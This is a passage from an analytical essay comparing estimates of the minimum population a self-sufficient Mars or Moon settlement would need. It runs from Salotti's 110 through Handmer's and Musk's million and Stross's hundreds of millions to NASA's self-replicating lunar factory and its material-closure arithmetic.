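The model describes an average year in which nothing serious goes wrong. Salotti lists what could cause a small society to collapse even if it has enough workers: infertility, sudden deaths, the loss of important equipment, violence between groups, lost know-how and lost motivation. He recommends starting with large stocks and spare parts and producing more than the minimum. He also calls for simulations of how likely a settlement of 110 would be to survive, but does not run any.

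His equation can at least show how many more people a reserve of labour would require. The minimum rises from 110 to about 150 if the settlers keep 10 per cent of their working hours free for emergencies, and to about 220 if they keep 20 per cent free. An epidemic that kept a fifth of the workforce in bed for a year would therefore leave a settlement of 110 well short of the hours it needs, even if everyone recovered.

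A reserve of hours helps only if people can do each other's jobs. Salotti adds up everyone's hours, so an idle farmer makes up for a missing chemist. In Turyshev's endurance calculation, by contrast, a surplus of one essential item cannot make up for a shortage of another. Salotti also assumes that the population will grow and includes some hours for new buildings, but he doesn't specify a growth rate or work out what each additional person would require.

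Arguello and colleagues simulated accidents but not industry. A proper test of the 110-person figure would simulate both, with random failures of particular machines and a workforce in which each person can do only certain jobs.

### Salotti's defence of the estimate

Salotti anticipated most of these criticisms. He describes 110 as a rough estimate with many uncertain assumptions, and presents the method as his contribution. He wants others to change the inputs and compare strategies, or compare Mars with the Moon. He suspects 110 people would not be enough on the Moon, where nights last about 14 days and greenhouses might need artificial light.

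The model is fairly sound as a method. It shows that simple technology reduces the hours of work needed, that the gains from sharing diminish as the population grows, and that looking after people takes a large share of the work in a small settlement. The estimate of 110 people is much weaker, because it depends on hours that nobody has measured and on uncertain exponents. Varying the exponents within Salotti's own ranges can more than double the estimate.

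He has since defended the number with more confidence than he expressed in 2020. Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars* quotes his response to the outpost study by Arguello and colleagues. He stood by 110 as his minimum and said that 22 people could not build and sustain an autonomous colony, that a simple dispute could lead to disaster, and that the settlers would need a wider range of skills and a larger gene pool. His model supports his view that 22 is too few, since each person would have to work about 13,300 hours per Martian year but would have only 7,213 hours available.

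## The case for about a million people

A million is probably the best-known estimate, because Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, has repeated it for more than a decade. Handmer gives a much fuller argument for it. Unlike Salotti, both assume a settlement with modern industry.

### Musk's reasons for a million

In a 2014 interview with Ross Andersen for the magazine Aeon, Musk said he wanted a million people so that the settlement would be genetically diverse and could recreate "the entire industrial base". He thought even a million people would have to be extraordinarily productive, since they would need to mine and refine every material on a planet with no trees, oil or ready supply of oxygen.

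A settlement would not need a million people for genetic reasons, since even Smith's cautious upper figure for a starship was 44,000. The case for a million must therefore rest on industry, but Musk did not say how many people any particular industry would need.

He gave no calculation in September 2016 either, when he presented SpaceX's plans at a space congress in Mexico. The published version of the talk, Musk's *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), states that a million people is the threshold for a self-sustaining city, and then works out how to transport them. With 100 passengers per ship, a million people need 10,000 trips. Ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months, when the planets line up. Musk wanted a fleet of about 1,000 ships and expected to need 20 to 50 of these launch windows, which gave him the range in the title of The Planetary Society's *A million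 people in 40 to 100 years* (2016).

The 10,000 trips are only for passengers. In 2014, Musk expected about ten cargo flights for every passenger flight, which would add 100,000 flights. A fleet of 1,000 ships would then need 110 launch windows, or nearly 240 years. The ship he proposed in 2016 could carry up to 450 tonnes, so the cargo flights would deliver up to 45 million tonnes, or 45 tonnes per settler. In his 2016 talk, Musk spoke only of "millions of tons", which suggests a few tonnes per settler.

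The difference matters for his plan because he wanted a ticket to cost no more than a typical American house, about $200,000, so that enough people could afford to go. At his target price of $140,000 a tonne, shipping 45 tonnes would add $6.3 million per settler.

### Why labour is the scarce input

Handmer estimates that moving a worker to Mars would cost over a million dollars, and that life support and other infrastructure would cost perhaps $10 million per person per year in the first decade. At 2,000 working hours a year, the infrastructure alone would cost $5,000 per hour worked. He therefore wants people on Earth to do all the work they can do remotely, including design, software, fault-finding and control of any machine that can operate with a signal delay of 5 to 40 minutes.

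The rest of the work still takes many people because, in his view, people are efficient enough only when they specialise. He says workers on Earth specialise in tens of thousands of jobs. If a complete industry needs 30,000 of them, each worker in a settlement with 100 workers would have to cover 300 jobs. A settlement of a million people, half of them working, would have about 17 workers for each job. That is enough to train successors and cover for illness, but it leaves little room for any job that needs a large crew.

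Handmer's argument also depends on each worker's output continuing to rise. In his example, a factory makes 1,000 bearings a day at first and 8,000 a day three launch windows later, with the same number of people. These workers began by running the bearing machines and now assemble the machines that build them. The city's population has also grown eightfold by then, so the share of people who make bearings has fallen to an eighth of what it was. Newcomers can therefore start industries the city doesn't yet have.

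Handmer applies the same reasoning to repairs, and wants imported machines to need perhaps a hundredth of the maintenance that similar ones need on Earth. One of his examples is a compressor that needs an hour of maintenance for every ten hours it runs. If it runs all year, it needs 876 hours of maintenance, so a technician who works 2,000 hours a year could look after two. With a hundredfold improvement, the same technician could look after nearly 230. But part of this reduction in maintenance depends on deliveries, because Handmer would replace many broken machines with new ones from Earth. Without imports, the settlers would have to build the replacements.

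Two larger savings also depend on Earth. During the growth phase, nearly all settlers arrive as trained adults, so the city avoids most of the work of raising and teaching children and caring for the old. Engineers on Earth do much of its design and programming. If the city lost contact with Earth, its people would have to do all of this themselves. In Salotti's model, household labour uses well over half of a small settlement's hours. A million immigrants with Earth's support could therefore get much more industrial work done than a million people on their own, though Handmer doesn't estimate how much more.

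### From oxygen to computers

Handmer decides what the city should make first by considering how hard each product is to make, how hard it is to ship and how badly the city would suffer without it. Production of each item begins in a workshop that can make almost anything slowly, then moves to a pilot plant and finally to a factory that meets all local demand. The table gives his tentative order for the products.

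| Product | Amount needed | What makes it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2,000 tonnes per returning ship | Comes from water or the atmosphere |
| Water and methane | 1,000 tonnes of water to make 400 tonnes of methane per ship | Easy with an aquifer or clean ice, hard if the ice is mixed with rock |
| Plastics | Many tonnes per person per launch window | Settlers can make them from methane |
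| Brick and concrete | Many tonnes per person per year | Mostly digging and crushing |
| Steel | Not given | Needs concentrated iron ore |
| Food | About 200 kg per person per year | May take an acre of cultivated land per person |
| Other metals and alloys | Dozens of elements | Each needs its own mine and processing plant |
| Motors, batteries and other electrical parts | Not given | Need a wide range of metals |
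| Medicines and appliances | A few tens of kg per person per launch window | Great variety in small quantities |
| Computers | Possibly tens of millions of chips a year | Hardest to make, easiest to import |

Oxygen comes first because ships burn it on the way home. A ship that delivers 150 tonnes of cargo needs 2,400 tonnes of oxygen and methane to return. A base that made only this propellant would produce 94 per cent of the mass it used, even if it imported every pump and computer. If the ships stopped coming, it would have little use for most of the propellant.

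Handmer thinks producing metals other than steel is probably the hardest technical step. It takes a lot of labour and saves relatively little imported cargo. Some of the mines could be hundreds of miles from the city, and he estimates that each step from the open surface towards a fully safe indoor space makes work roughly ten times easier. Factories can be indoors, but mines are harder to enclose, so he expects mining to add more to the demand for labour than manufacturing.

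Computers weigh almost nothing, so leaving them until last makes sense while a reliable supplier exists. But until the city makes its own, nearly every machine there depends on an imported part. Handmer accepts that for one to three decades the city would be too large to evacuate and too small to survive alone.

### What 620,000 tonnes of cargo would include

Handmer also modelled how quickly ships of SpaceX's 2016 design could deliver people and equipment. He estimated how many ships factories could build and how often each could fly, and assumed that each new settler would need less cargo as local industry grew. In his model, the first ten people land in 2027 and use 90 tonnes each. This falls to about a tonne per passenger by 2033 and eventually to half a tonne, which covers the passenger and food for the journey. The population reaches a million in 2050, by which time the ships have carried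 620,000 tonnes.

Passengers and their food account for 500,000 tonnes of that total, at half a tonne for each of a million people. The remaining 120,000 tonnes, or 120 kilograms per inhabitant, has to cover all imported machinery, so Martian industry would have to supply nearly everything else.

Handmer suggests planning for 1.5 megawatts of power per person, at first mostly to make propellant. He calculates that enough solar panels to supply this would weigh 3 tonnes per person if they were as light as paper. A million people would need 3 million tonnes of panels, nearly five times the weight of all the cargo in his model. Unless they used nuclear reactors, which he also considers, the settlers would have to make most of their own panels, probably long before he expects them to make computer chips.

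Handmer began with a schematic curve in which a settlement becomes more self-sufficient as it grows and no longer needs crucial technology from Earth at some population, probably above a million. He used the curve to work out how much cargo each settler would need. The model doesn't test the curve, so the 620,000 tonnes that depends on it isn't evidence that a million people could be self-sufficient.

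### Whether the growth figures add up

Handmer writes that 100 people, doubling every 26 months, would become a million in about 40 years. It would take about 29 years, because growing 10,000-fold takes 13.3 doublings. He probably got 40 by rounding, since elsewhere he treats this growth rate as very roughly tenfold per decade, when it is almost 25-fold. His shipping model reaches a million in 23 years, mainly because the population grows from 10 to about 10,000 in the first eight years.

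Faster population growth brings self-sufficiency forward by less than 11 years, because the critical population is still higher at the earlier date. In Handmer's scenario, it falls from 100 million to one million over 40 years as automation and better processes let each person produce more. If the critical population falls in proportion to output per person, output per person would have to rise by about 12 per cent a year for four decades. Handmer gives the same rate for China's economic growth, but that is growth in total output, not output per person.

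The table shows when the number of settlers would reach the critical population if both change at a constant rate. Only the first row is based on the book's figures.

| Population growth from 100 people | Critical population after 40 years, starting from 100 million | Years until they meet | Population at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold per decade | 1 million | 40 | 1 million |
| Doubling every 26 months | 1 million | 32 | 2.6 million |
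| Doubling every 26 months | 10 million | 37 | 12 million |
| Doubling every 26 months | 100 million (no improvement) | 43 | 100 million |

With doubling every 26 months, the population passes a million in year 29, but the critical population is still about 3.6 million. In this calculation, slower technical progress delays self-sufficiency by only a few years but multiplies the number of people needed by five or forty. It is doubtful that ships could keep up with the larger numbers, since in Handmer's own model growth falls below a doubling per launch window from 2045, when passengers fill all the available space.

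The smallest country Handmer considers potentially self-sufficient has 51 million people, and he says that his figure of a million involves a lot of improvement in processes and "some hand waving". In another passage, he supposes that the best estimate might still be 10 million some twenty years after the first landings, and expects it to fall later to below a million, perhaps below tens of thousands. His figure is probably not independent of Musk's, because he follows SpaceX's plans closely and uses a million throughout the book before asking how one might estimate it.

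### What a million people might still import

Other studies of a million-person settlement have mostly taken the number as given. The planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt did so in *Feeding One Million People on Mars* (2019), which covers only the food supply. They concluded that within about a hundred years a growing settlement could feed itself on crops, insects and meat grown from cells, though it would have to import a lot of food until then. Their conclusion leaves open whether the settlers could also make their farming equipment.

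The Mars Society, which campaigns for settlement, held a design contest for a colony of 1,000 people in 2019 and another for a city of a million in 2020. In both, it asked designers to plan for local production of food, clothing, shelter, power, vehicles and machines, and allowed imports of a small number of key components, such as advanced electronics. The society thus expected the city, though a thousand times larger, to depend on Earth for much the same products. But because the rules already allowed these imports, the contests are weak evidence about whether a million people could make the electronics too.

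According to Handmer's summary of *The Case for Mars*, Robert Zubrin, the society's president, thinks that industrial independence will take millions of people and many centuries, and that settlers will have to trade for light, valuable goods until then. Handmer objects that a society of independent homesteaders would use labour inefficiently and could stay dependent on imports indefinitely.

Much of their disagreement over timing is about immigration. Handmer estimates that births alone could double a population about every 20 years at best. At that rate, 100 people would take about 270 years to become a million, so he too would expect the process to take centuries without mass immigration.

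Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, doubted that even a million people would be enough for Musk's proposed colony. One reason to share his doubt is that, as the table above shows, the settlement would need about 12 million people if productivity improved only tenfold over 40 years.

### Musk's shift to the Moon

A Mars colony of a million people has since become a condition of Musk's pay. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that the company's board granted him a billion restricted shares in January 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, quotes the main conditions: SpaceX has to reach a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The company gave no date for this. The quoted condition does not require self-sufficiency,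 so a colony that imported all its computers could meet it.

In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. In the post, reproduced in Gamereactor's *Everything you need to know about Musk's plan*, he said he thought this might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. SpaceX would start building a city on Mars in about five to seven years. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon* reports that he had dismissed the Moon as "a distraction" in January 2025 and that he has often missed his own deadlines.

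In his 2017 paper, Musk preferred Mars because the Moon is smaller, has fewer resources and no atmosphere, and has a 28-day cycle of day and night. The Moon still has those drawbacks, but he now argues that engineers can test and correct their designs much faster there. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, whereas a trip to Mars takes about six months and the next launch window may be two years away.

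Frequent deliveries would make a lunar city easier to build but weaken the pressure to make difficult products locally. A Mars base has to store at least 26 months of spare parts, while a lunar base could keep a few weeks' supply and order the rest. Musk gave no population for the lunar city in his announcement. A city could also be "self-growing" while still importing its electronics. SpaceX still calls a lunar presence a "stepping stone" to a civilisation on Mars, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

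In August 2026, Musk told investors that SpaceX would build factories on the Moon to make AI satellites, with robots doing much of the work (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Musk gave no details about the robots, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*. The satellite parts he planned to make on the Moon were solar panels and radiators. Making bulky parts locally and importing lighter, more complex ones would fit Handmer's order of production, and would leave the factories dependent on Earth.

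## The case for tens of millions or more

Handmer assumed that his million people would have machines and methods that did not yet exist. In a July 2010 blog post, "Insufficient Data", Stross estimated that maintaining the technology of the time, without improving it, would take between 100 million and a billion people. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprints much of his argument.

### Stross's count of specialists

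Stross got the upper figure by adding up the populations of the regions that ran the modern economy at the time. In a passage quoted in *What Is the Minimum Size for a Planetary Settlement?* (2010), he listed North America's free-trade area, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. He left out the rest of China because more than half of its people were still agrarian. The regions he counted maintained modern technology with some raw materials from elsewhere, so they are evidence that about a billion people are enough.

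The evidence for the lower figure is thinner. Stross thought civil aviation alone might need half a million people to cover its specialities. He also pointed to mining and refining, from crude oil to metals such as yttrium and lanthanum, and to the universities that train new experts. If half of a population of 100 million worked, it would have 50 million workers, enough for a hundred sectors as large as his aviation sector. A modern economy may well have that many, but the half million is a guess, and it depends on how much people fly. A fleet of ten airliners needs far fewer pilots and mechanics than a fleet of ten thousand, though it may need nearly as many kinds of engineer.

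Stross expected the number to be large partly because familiar products have become much harder to make and repair. In the early 19th century, a sailing ship's crew could maintain the whole ship with the tools and skills on board. Nobody can do that with an airliner, and probably not with a car. *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell 2010) took up Stross's question on the blog Crooked Timber, where a reader, Allen Hazen, compared two locomotives. George Stephenson could build his steam locomotive, the Rocket, with the workers available in the early 19th century. A diesel locomotive takes the same basic metalworking, plus better alloys, electronic controls, and heavy electrical machinery such as generators and motors, and nobody in Stephenson's time had the skills for these additions.

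Stross estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of people design and build a spacesuit. Salotti's settlement has about three full-time workers to make all its clothes, including spacesuits. The settlers would start with finished designs, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

Stross accepted that the added complexity makes products safer, cheaper to run and more comfortable, but settlers might give up some of those benefits. Another of Farrell's readers pointed out that the 1960s airliners to which Stross had compared modern cars could already cross oceans. In *What Is the Minimum Size for a Planetary Settlement?*, a blogger argues that the relevant population is the one that could support a "Mad Men"-era society, which he suspects is much smaller.

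Stross thought a complex society could not simplify itself without losing the efficiency that keeps everyone supplied. The possibility of a simpler society does not refute his range, because his question was about present-day technology, but it weakens his conclusion that an independent Mars colony would have to start with a hundred million people.

### Replacing each generation of experts

Stross also counted the people needed to train new specialists. In his example, a niche has 500 experts and needs 20 recruits a year, which implies that each expert works for about 25 years. If careers lasted 40 years, the niche would need only 12 or 13 annually. He added future teachers and an allowance for people who drop out or find they chose the wrong career.

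Suppose that training takes five years, a fifth of the students leave at the end without joining the profession, and there is one teacher for every ten students. To get 20 recruits, the niche needs 25 new students a year. It then has 125 students and 12 or 13 teachers at any time, so 500 experts become about 640 people. In general,

people per niche = experts × [1 + (training years ÷ career years) ÷ (1 − dropout rate) × (1 + teachers per student)]

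With these inputs, a niche of any size needs about 28 students and teachers for every 100 experts. The required population depends far more on the number of niches and the number of experts in each than on training. The table below applies the formula to an economy with 30,000 niches, assuming that experts, students and teachers make up half the population.

| Experts in each niche | New students | Students at any time | Total population |
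|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 a year | 125 | About 38 million |
| 17 | One every 14 months | About 4 | About 1.3 million |
| 5 | One every four years | About 1 | About 380,000 |

The training argument therefore supports a figure of tens of millions of people only if most niches need hundreds of experts. Stross used 500 as a hypothetical example. The middle row has about as many experts per job as a city of a million could support.

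Very small niches have problems that the formula leaves out. A course for one student takes nearly as much preparation as a course for twenty. If a niche has five experts and its only student drops out, it may have to manage with four for several years. But neither problem obviously requires 500 people, except where there is enough work to keep 500 busy.

### Whether written records could replace experts

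One explanation for the simple toolkit of isolated Tasmania is that people copy their teachers imperfectly, so a small group can lose skills over time. Farrell suggested that this might raise Stross's estimate of the population needed, though he noted that the explanation seemed to rest more on models than on direct evidence.

Several of his readers replied that industrial societies write things down. One argued that the first people to build any technology had no manual, so a society with the general industry of the 1940s could build a nuclear power plant from plans. Another answered that the original inventors had other experts and working suppliers around them, and had to make only one new thing at a time.

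Good records would probably let a working industry recover an occasional lost skill, but would help much less if it lost hundreds at once. A settlement with good records could keep fewer experts in each niche, as long as it had enough spare labour to relearn a lost skill before the machines that depended on it failed.

Records are also incomplete. One of the readers said, without giving references, that factories with identical plans and equipment can have very different productivity, and that restarting production of a major weapons system from plans and surviving examples costs only slightly less than inventing it again. If he is right, a settlement would have to plan for nearly as much work as the original development each time it lost an important skill.

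Some skills need regular practice as well as instruction. Farrell's readers gave surgery as an example, since surgeons in a small society would get enough practice only at common operations. Suppose one person in 100,000 needs a certain operation each year. A population of 100 million would have 1,000 cases a year, a city of a million would have ten, and a town of 10,000 would have one a decade. One reader thought it takes about two million people to support a modern medical school. Losing the rarer kinds of surgery would shorten some lives but would not stop the factories, so this is a stronger argument that modern medicine needs a large population than that survival does.

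### Customers for computer chips

In *Minimum Population to Support High Tech?* (2013), a blogger guessed that supporting high technology would take 30 to 50 million people, somewhat fewer than Stross's number, with at least three to five million of them in a single urban area. He took advanced computer chips as the defining product of modern technology, because a society able to design and make them would have most of the other skills it needed. Chip factories need extremely pure chemicals and water, a great deal of electricity, and machines that position parts to within billionths of a metre. Their engineers also need schools, doctors, plumbers and farmers.

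Much of his argument is about customers. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, so its owners have to sell chips for millions of devices, and more likely tens of millions, to people who can afford them. A reader of Farrell's post made a similar argument, using a 1970s estimate that it took over 150,000 people to justify one chip designer. By that estimate, a city of a million would have six or seven. *The Economics of Colonization*, by a game designer, also argues that a society may know how to make something but be too small to make it economically.

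A company needs customers to recover its investment in a chip factory, but a settlement that would die without chips could run one at a loss. It could also keep making an old design for decades with few designers. It would still have to supply the labour for the factory and everything it uses. The blogger did not count that labour, so the estimate of 30 to 50 million is no better supported than Stross's 100 million.

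### Why a billion is probably plenty

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed Stross's question in July 2010, in *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*. He guessed that if the world had only a billion people, mostly from the wealthier countries, they would be about 15 per cent poorer. Poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports, which allows more specialisation and spreads fixed costs over more customers. He thought the number needed would be much higher if the smaller world kept the existing mix of rich and poor.

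Economic growth of 2 per cent a year would make up a loss of 15 per cent in about eight years. On Cowen's guess, the remaining billion would be roughly as well off as people in rich countries were in the early 2000s. They would be far from losing the ability to make computers, so on his view the critical population must be well below a billion, though his estimate doesn't indicate how far below.

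In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, John Quiggin (2025) discusses falling birth rates, which might reduce the world's population to a billion by about 2400. He points out that the industrial countries of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) made nearly everything a modern economy required in the second half of the 20th century, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. They bought some raw materials from poorer countries. Few people worked to produce those materials, but the OECD could not necessarily have done without them. A closed society of the same size would need its own deposits and some additional miners.

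He also made a rough calculation for the United States:

400 million Americans + 100 million people making goods for them + 100 million people supplying those workers = 600 million

Handmer's 2018 list gives the United States about 325 million people, so the first number is too high. The other two are rougher. Quiggin based them on trade making up only about 20 per cent of American output, but many exporting countries have lower wages, so a dollar of imports may take more labour to produce than a dollar of American goods. If each foreign group were twice as large as he assumed, the total would be 800 million, still below a billion. The 20 per cent is also a share of value, so it doesn't measure how many imports are small items that whole industries depend on.

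Quiggin considered how many people would be enough, but did not try to find the minimum. For the lower end, he cited Stross's 100 million and added that the number might rise as technology becomes more complex. One of his readers expected automation to lower the number instead, and thought half a million to a million people could eventually be enough.

In *Will fewer kids mean fewer scientists* (December 2025), Quiggin estimated that the world has about 3 million active researchers, partly by assuming that the 1.5 million people with Google Scholar profiles are at least half of the total. Those researchers would be 0.3 per cent of a population of a billion, or about 1 per cent including assistants and technicians. If 40 per cent of young people went to university, supplying this workforce would require 2.5 per cent of the students to take science degrees and a third of those to go on to graduate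 study.

A billion people could easily supply 10 million researchers and support staff, but these would be 10 per cent of a population of 100 million, or perhaps a fifth of its workers, and a city of a million could not supply them. But Stross asked only about maintaining technology, while Quiggin's count covers all research, including the humanities. A society that stopped looking for new discoveries could manage with far fewer researchers, although it would still need some to solve new problems with old machines.

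### What trading countries can make

Existing countries provide a partial check on these guesses. Handmer considered six countries potentially self-sufficient. The smallest was South Korea, with 51 million people, but he listed both South Korea and Germany as parts of larger blocs. He also noted that Russia had not been competitive in computer technology since the 1980s.

If South Korea qualifies only with help from its neighbours, the relevant population is the whole bloc's. By Handmer's figures, South Korea and Japan together had 179 million people, not counting China. The five largest western European countries on his list had 318 million. His list is therefore better evidence that a few hundred million people are enough than that South Korea's 51 million are.

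Even the blocs may not be fully self-sufficient. Making the finished products on Handmer's list, such as aircraft and rockets, is easier than being industrially self-sufficient, because a country can build an aircraft with imported alloys, bearings and machine tools.

The gaps in a trading country's industry are weak evidence too, because countries specialise when it pays. A country that imports all its computers may do so only because that is cheaper than making them. Handmer observes that several medium-sized countries have lost industries because factories serving a small home market could not compete with cheap imports. He doesn't expect that problem on Mars, where shipping costs would protect local factories. But he also thinks many advanced countries could no longer rebuild the industries they have lost, so a country that chose to import something may now be unable to make it.

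His main example of such dependence is Iceland, which he expects to fall back to the 18th or 19th century without trade. But he also thinks Icelanders could make many of the goods they import locally with some planning. A large share of their imports goes into smelting aluminium for export, which they could stop doing if they were cut off.

Handmer asks whether one shipload of carefully chosen cargo could prevent the decline indefinitely. The largest container ship of 2018 could carry almost 200,000 tonnes, or about 600 kilograms for each Icelander. Fuel would be the most urgent problem, since fuel-powered machines let each person do 10 to 100 times as much work. Iceland has plenty of electricity, so he suggests running the machines from cables and batteries. He has no ready answer for replacing electronics, medicines, metals and plastics. The example shows how badly an unprepared trading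 country might suffer, but not what 335,000 people could achieve if they spent decades preparing.

A comparison with Guam suggests that his forecast for Iceland may be too gloomy. According to one of Farrell's readers, the Spanish colony there had between 3,000 and 5,000 people and was almost entirely isolated for about 150 years. One trading fleet visited each year, and the colonists imported little except modest amounts of iron. They still kept early 18th-century technology, and had blacksmiths, a printing press and a glassblower. The reader gave no sources, and the imported iron mattered. But Iceland has about 70 times as many people as the colony had, so if the reader's account is correct, a shortage of people probably wouldn't push Iceland back to 18th-century technology.

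### Countries with restricted trade

Cuba and North Korea have had strong reasons to replace their imports, so they are better tests of self-sufficiency than countries that trade freely. In Handmer's 2018 account, both had failed. Cuba had taken 20 years to recover from an energy crisis and still had to import or recycle nearly all its advanced industrial products. In North Korea, a lasting petroleum shortage had caused mechanised farming to collapse and led to persistent starvation.

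Both countries ran short of fuel, and a country's fuel supply depends heavily on its geology. A country of 100 million without enough oil could have had the same crisis. A larger population might have found substitutes sooner, but neither case shows how large it would have to be.

North Korea, a country of 25 million, has also built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but it fails to feed its people reliably. This fits Handmer's view that making any one thing is much easier than making everything.

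Handmer notes that North Korea initially led the peninsula's industrial development. South Korea now has about twice as many people, but that difference seems far too small to explain why the North has hunger while the South makes computer components and large ships. Trade, access to fuel and the quality of government are more likely explanations.

Poor government makes both isolated countries look less capable than a well-run society of the same size would be. Legal trade and smuggling make them look more capable, because some of the goods people use there come from abroad. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. A much better test would be a well-governed country with its own fuel and ores that lost its trade for several decades, but none of the countries Handmer discusses fits.

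## The case for very few people or none

All the estimates of industrial labour so far assume that people do much of the work. If machines could mine, manufacture, repair and manage everything, including their own replacements, the critical population would be zero. The product list would also be shorter, since nobody would need food, clothes or schools. The household labour that takes up most of the hours in Salotti's model would disappear.

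### How a machine could copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study how a machine might build a copy of itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes his simplest design. The machine has an arm and a memory tape, and sits among loose spare parts. Following the instructions on the tape, it picks up one part at a time and checks whether it is the right one. It throws back the wrong parts and attaches the right ones to the new machine. When the new machine is complete, the original copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on.

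In von Neumann's design, a self-reproducing machine uses its instruction tape twice. It first follows the tape to build the body of the new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore never has to describe itself. This answers what was a common objection, that such a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

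*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a computer simulation of a similar scheme, with 19 small machines made from eight kinds of block. Both schemes use ready-made parts, which avoids most of the industrial problem. NASA's team gave the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, the engineer Alex Ellery defines a *universal constructor* as a machine that can make any physical product, including a copy of itself, given a program, energy and suitable raw materials. A self-sufficient base would have to make those materials from rock, which in practice is most of the difficulty.

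### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 team sketched a factory that would do this on the Moon. It would land as a 100-tonne "seed", take a year to unpack, and then make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

| Subsystem | Purpose | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
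| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes reagents | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Makes parts, tools and electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6–7 |
| Central computer | Controls the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The team called these estimates crude. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered very roughly that much. The fabrication estimate is the least certain. Its lower end, 137 kilograms, can't include the 3 tonnes that the same table gives for electronics production.

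If every factory made one copy per working year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all the factories work together on one copy at a time. That gives about 12,400 factories, producing over 1.2 million tonnes a year. But it assumes that a thousand factories can finish a copy in a thousandth of the time one factory would take, which is like setting α to 1 in Salotti's model. The table also allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the lunar night.

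The team aimed for a factory that ran itself, but it also considered having workers on Earth control the machines directly or supervise them, and having people live in the factory and help it replicate. The factory might grow equally well in each case, but only the fully autonomous version has a critical population of zero.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

NASA's team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts but relies on operators elsewhere lacks information closure and would stop if it lost contact with them.

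Closing the list of parts is difficult because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose every part on the list adds, on average, r new kinds of part. The complete list is then

total kinds of part = initial kinds ÷ (1 − r)

A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs 2,000 in total if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9, and 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team argued that a complete list must be possible, since the machines on Earth already make all the other machines. This shows the list is finite, but not that the machines needed to make everything on it would fit into 100 tonnes. The team accepted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

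Rare elements cause a similar problem. For each element, the team calculated how much soil the factory must process per kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = element's share of the machinery ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil in the dark plains is 6.8 per cent aluminium. If a factory is 20 per cent aluminium and recovers 93 per cent of what it digs up, it needs about 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery to supply the aluminium. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil, so if the factory is just 0.5 per cent copper, it needs about 370 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, more than a hundred times as much. It can extract the aluminium from the same soil, so the total is set by the element that requires the most digging.

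The team compared three mixes of materials. Each needed between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach 90 per cent closure. Full closure required 45 kilograms for the lunar factory, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. A 100-tonne copy would therefore need 4,500 tonnes of soil with the lunar factory's mix and almost 300,000 with the American one.

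Designers can avoid some of this work by choosing common materials. For example, the lunar factory's wires were aluminium insulated with spun basalt. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also favours simple designs and common minerals, but proposes adding material from asteroids to reach full closure on the Moon.

Computer chips are hard to make even though silicon is plentiful. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) attributes much of the complexity of self-replicating machines to semiconductors. The first step in refining silicon needs temperatures above 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), and later steps need sterile, tightly controlled conditions and sophisticated quality checks. *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* quotes Ellery as saying that solid-state electronics would be "virtually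 impossible on the moon", so he has considered vacuum tubes instead. Tubes are bulky, so they would suit a motor controller much better than the central computer of an automated factory.

### Growing on imported parts

The hardest parts to make are often light, so a factory with a reliable supplier can import them cheaply. NASA's team called these "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Motors could be another. Earlier studies had found that factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure.

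At 95 per cent closure by mass, a 100-tonne copy of a factory needs 95 tonnes of local parts and 5 tonnes of imports. A 100-tonne shipment could therefore supply the imported parts for 20 new factories, instead of delivering one complete factory. But the imports grow with the industry. The table shows the imports needed to go from one factory to 1,024 (ten doublings), and then to maintain them if imported parts last ten years.

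| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for ten doublings | Yearly imports to maintain 1,024 factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 1,024 tonnes |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 5,115 tonnes | 512 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 102 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

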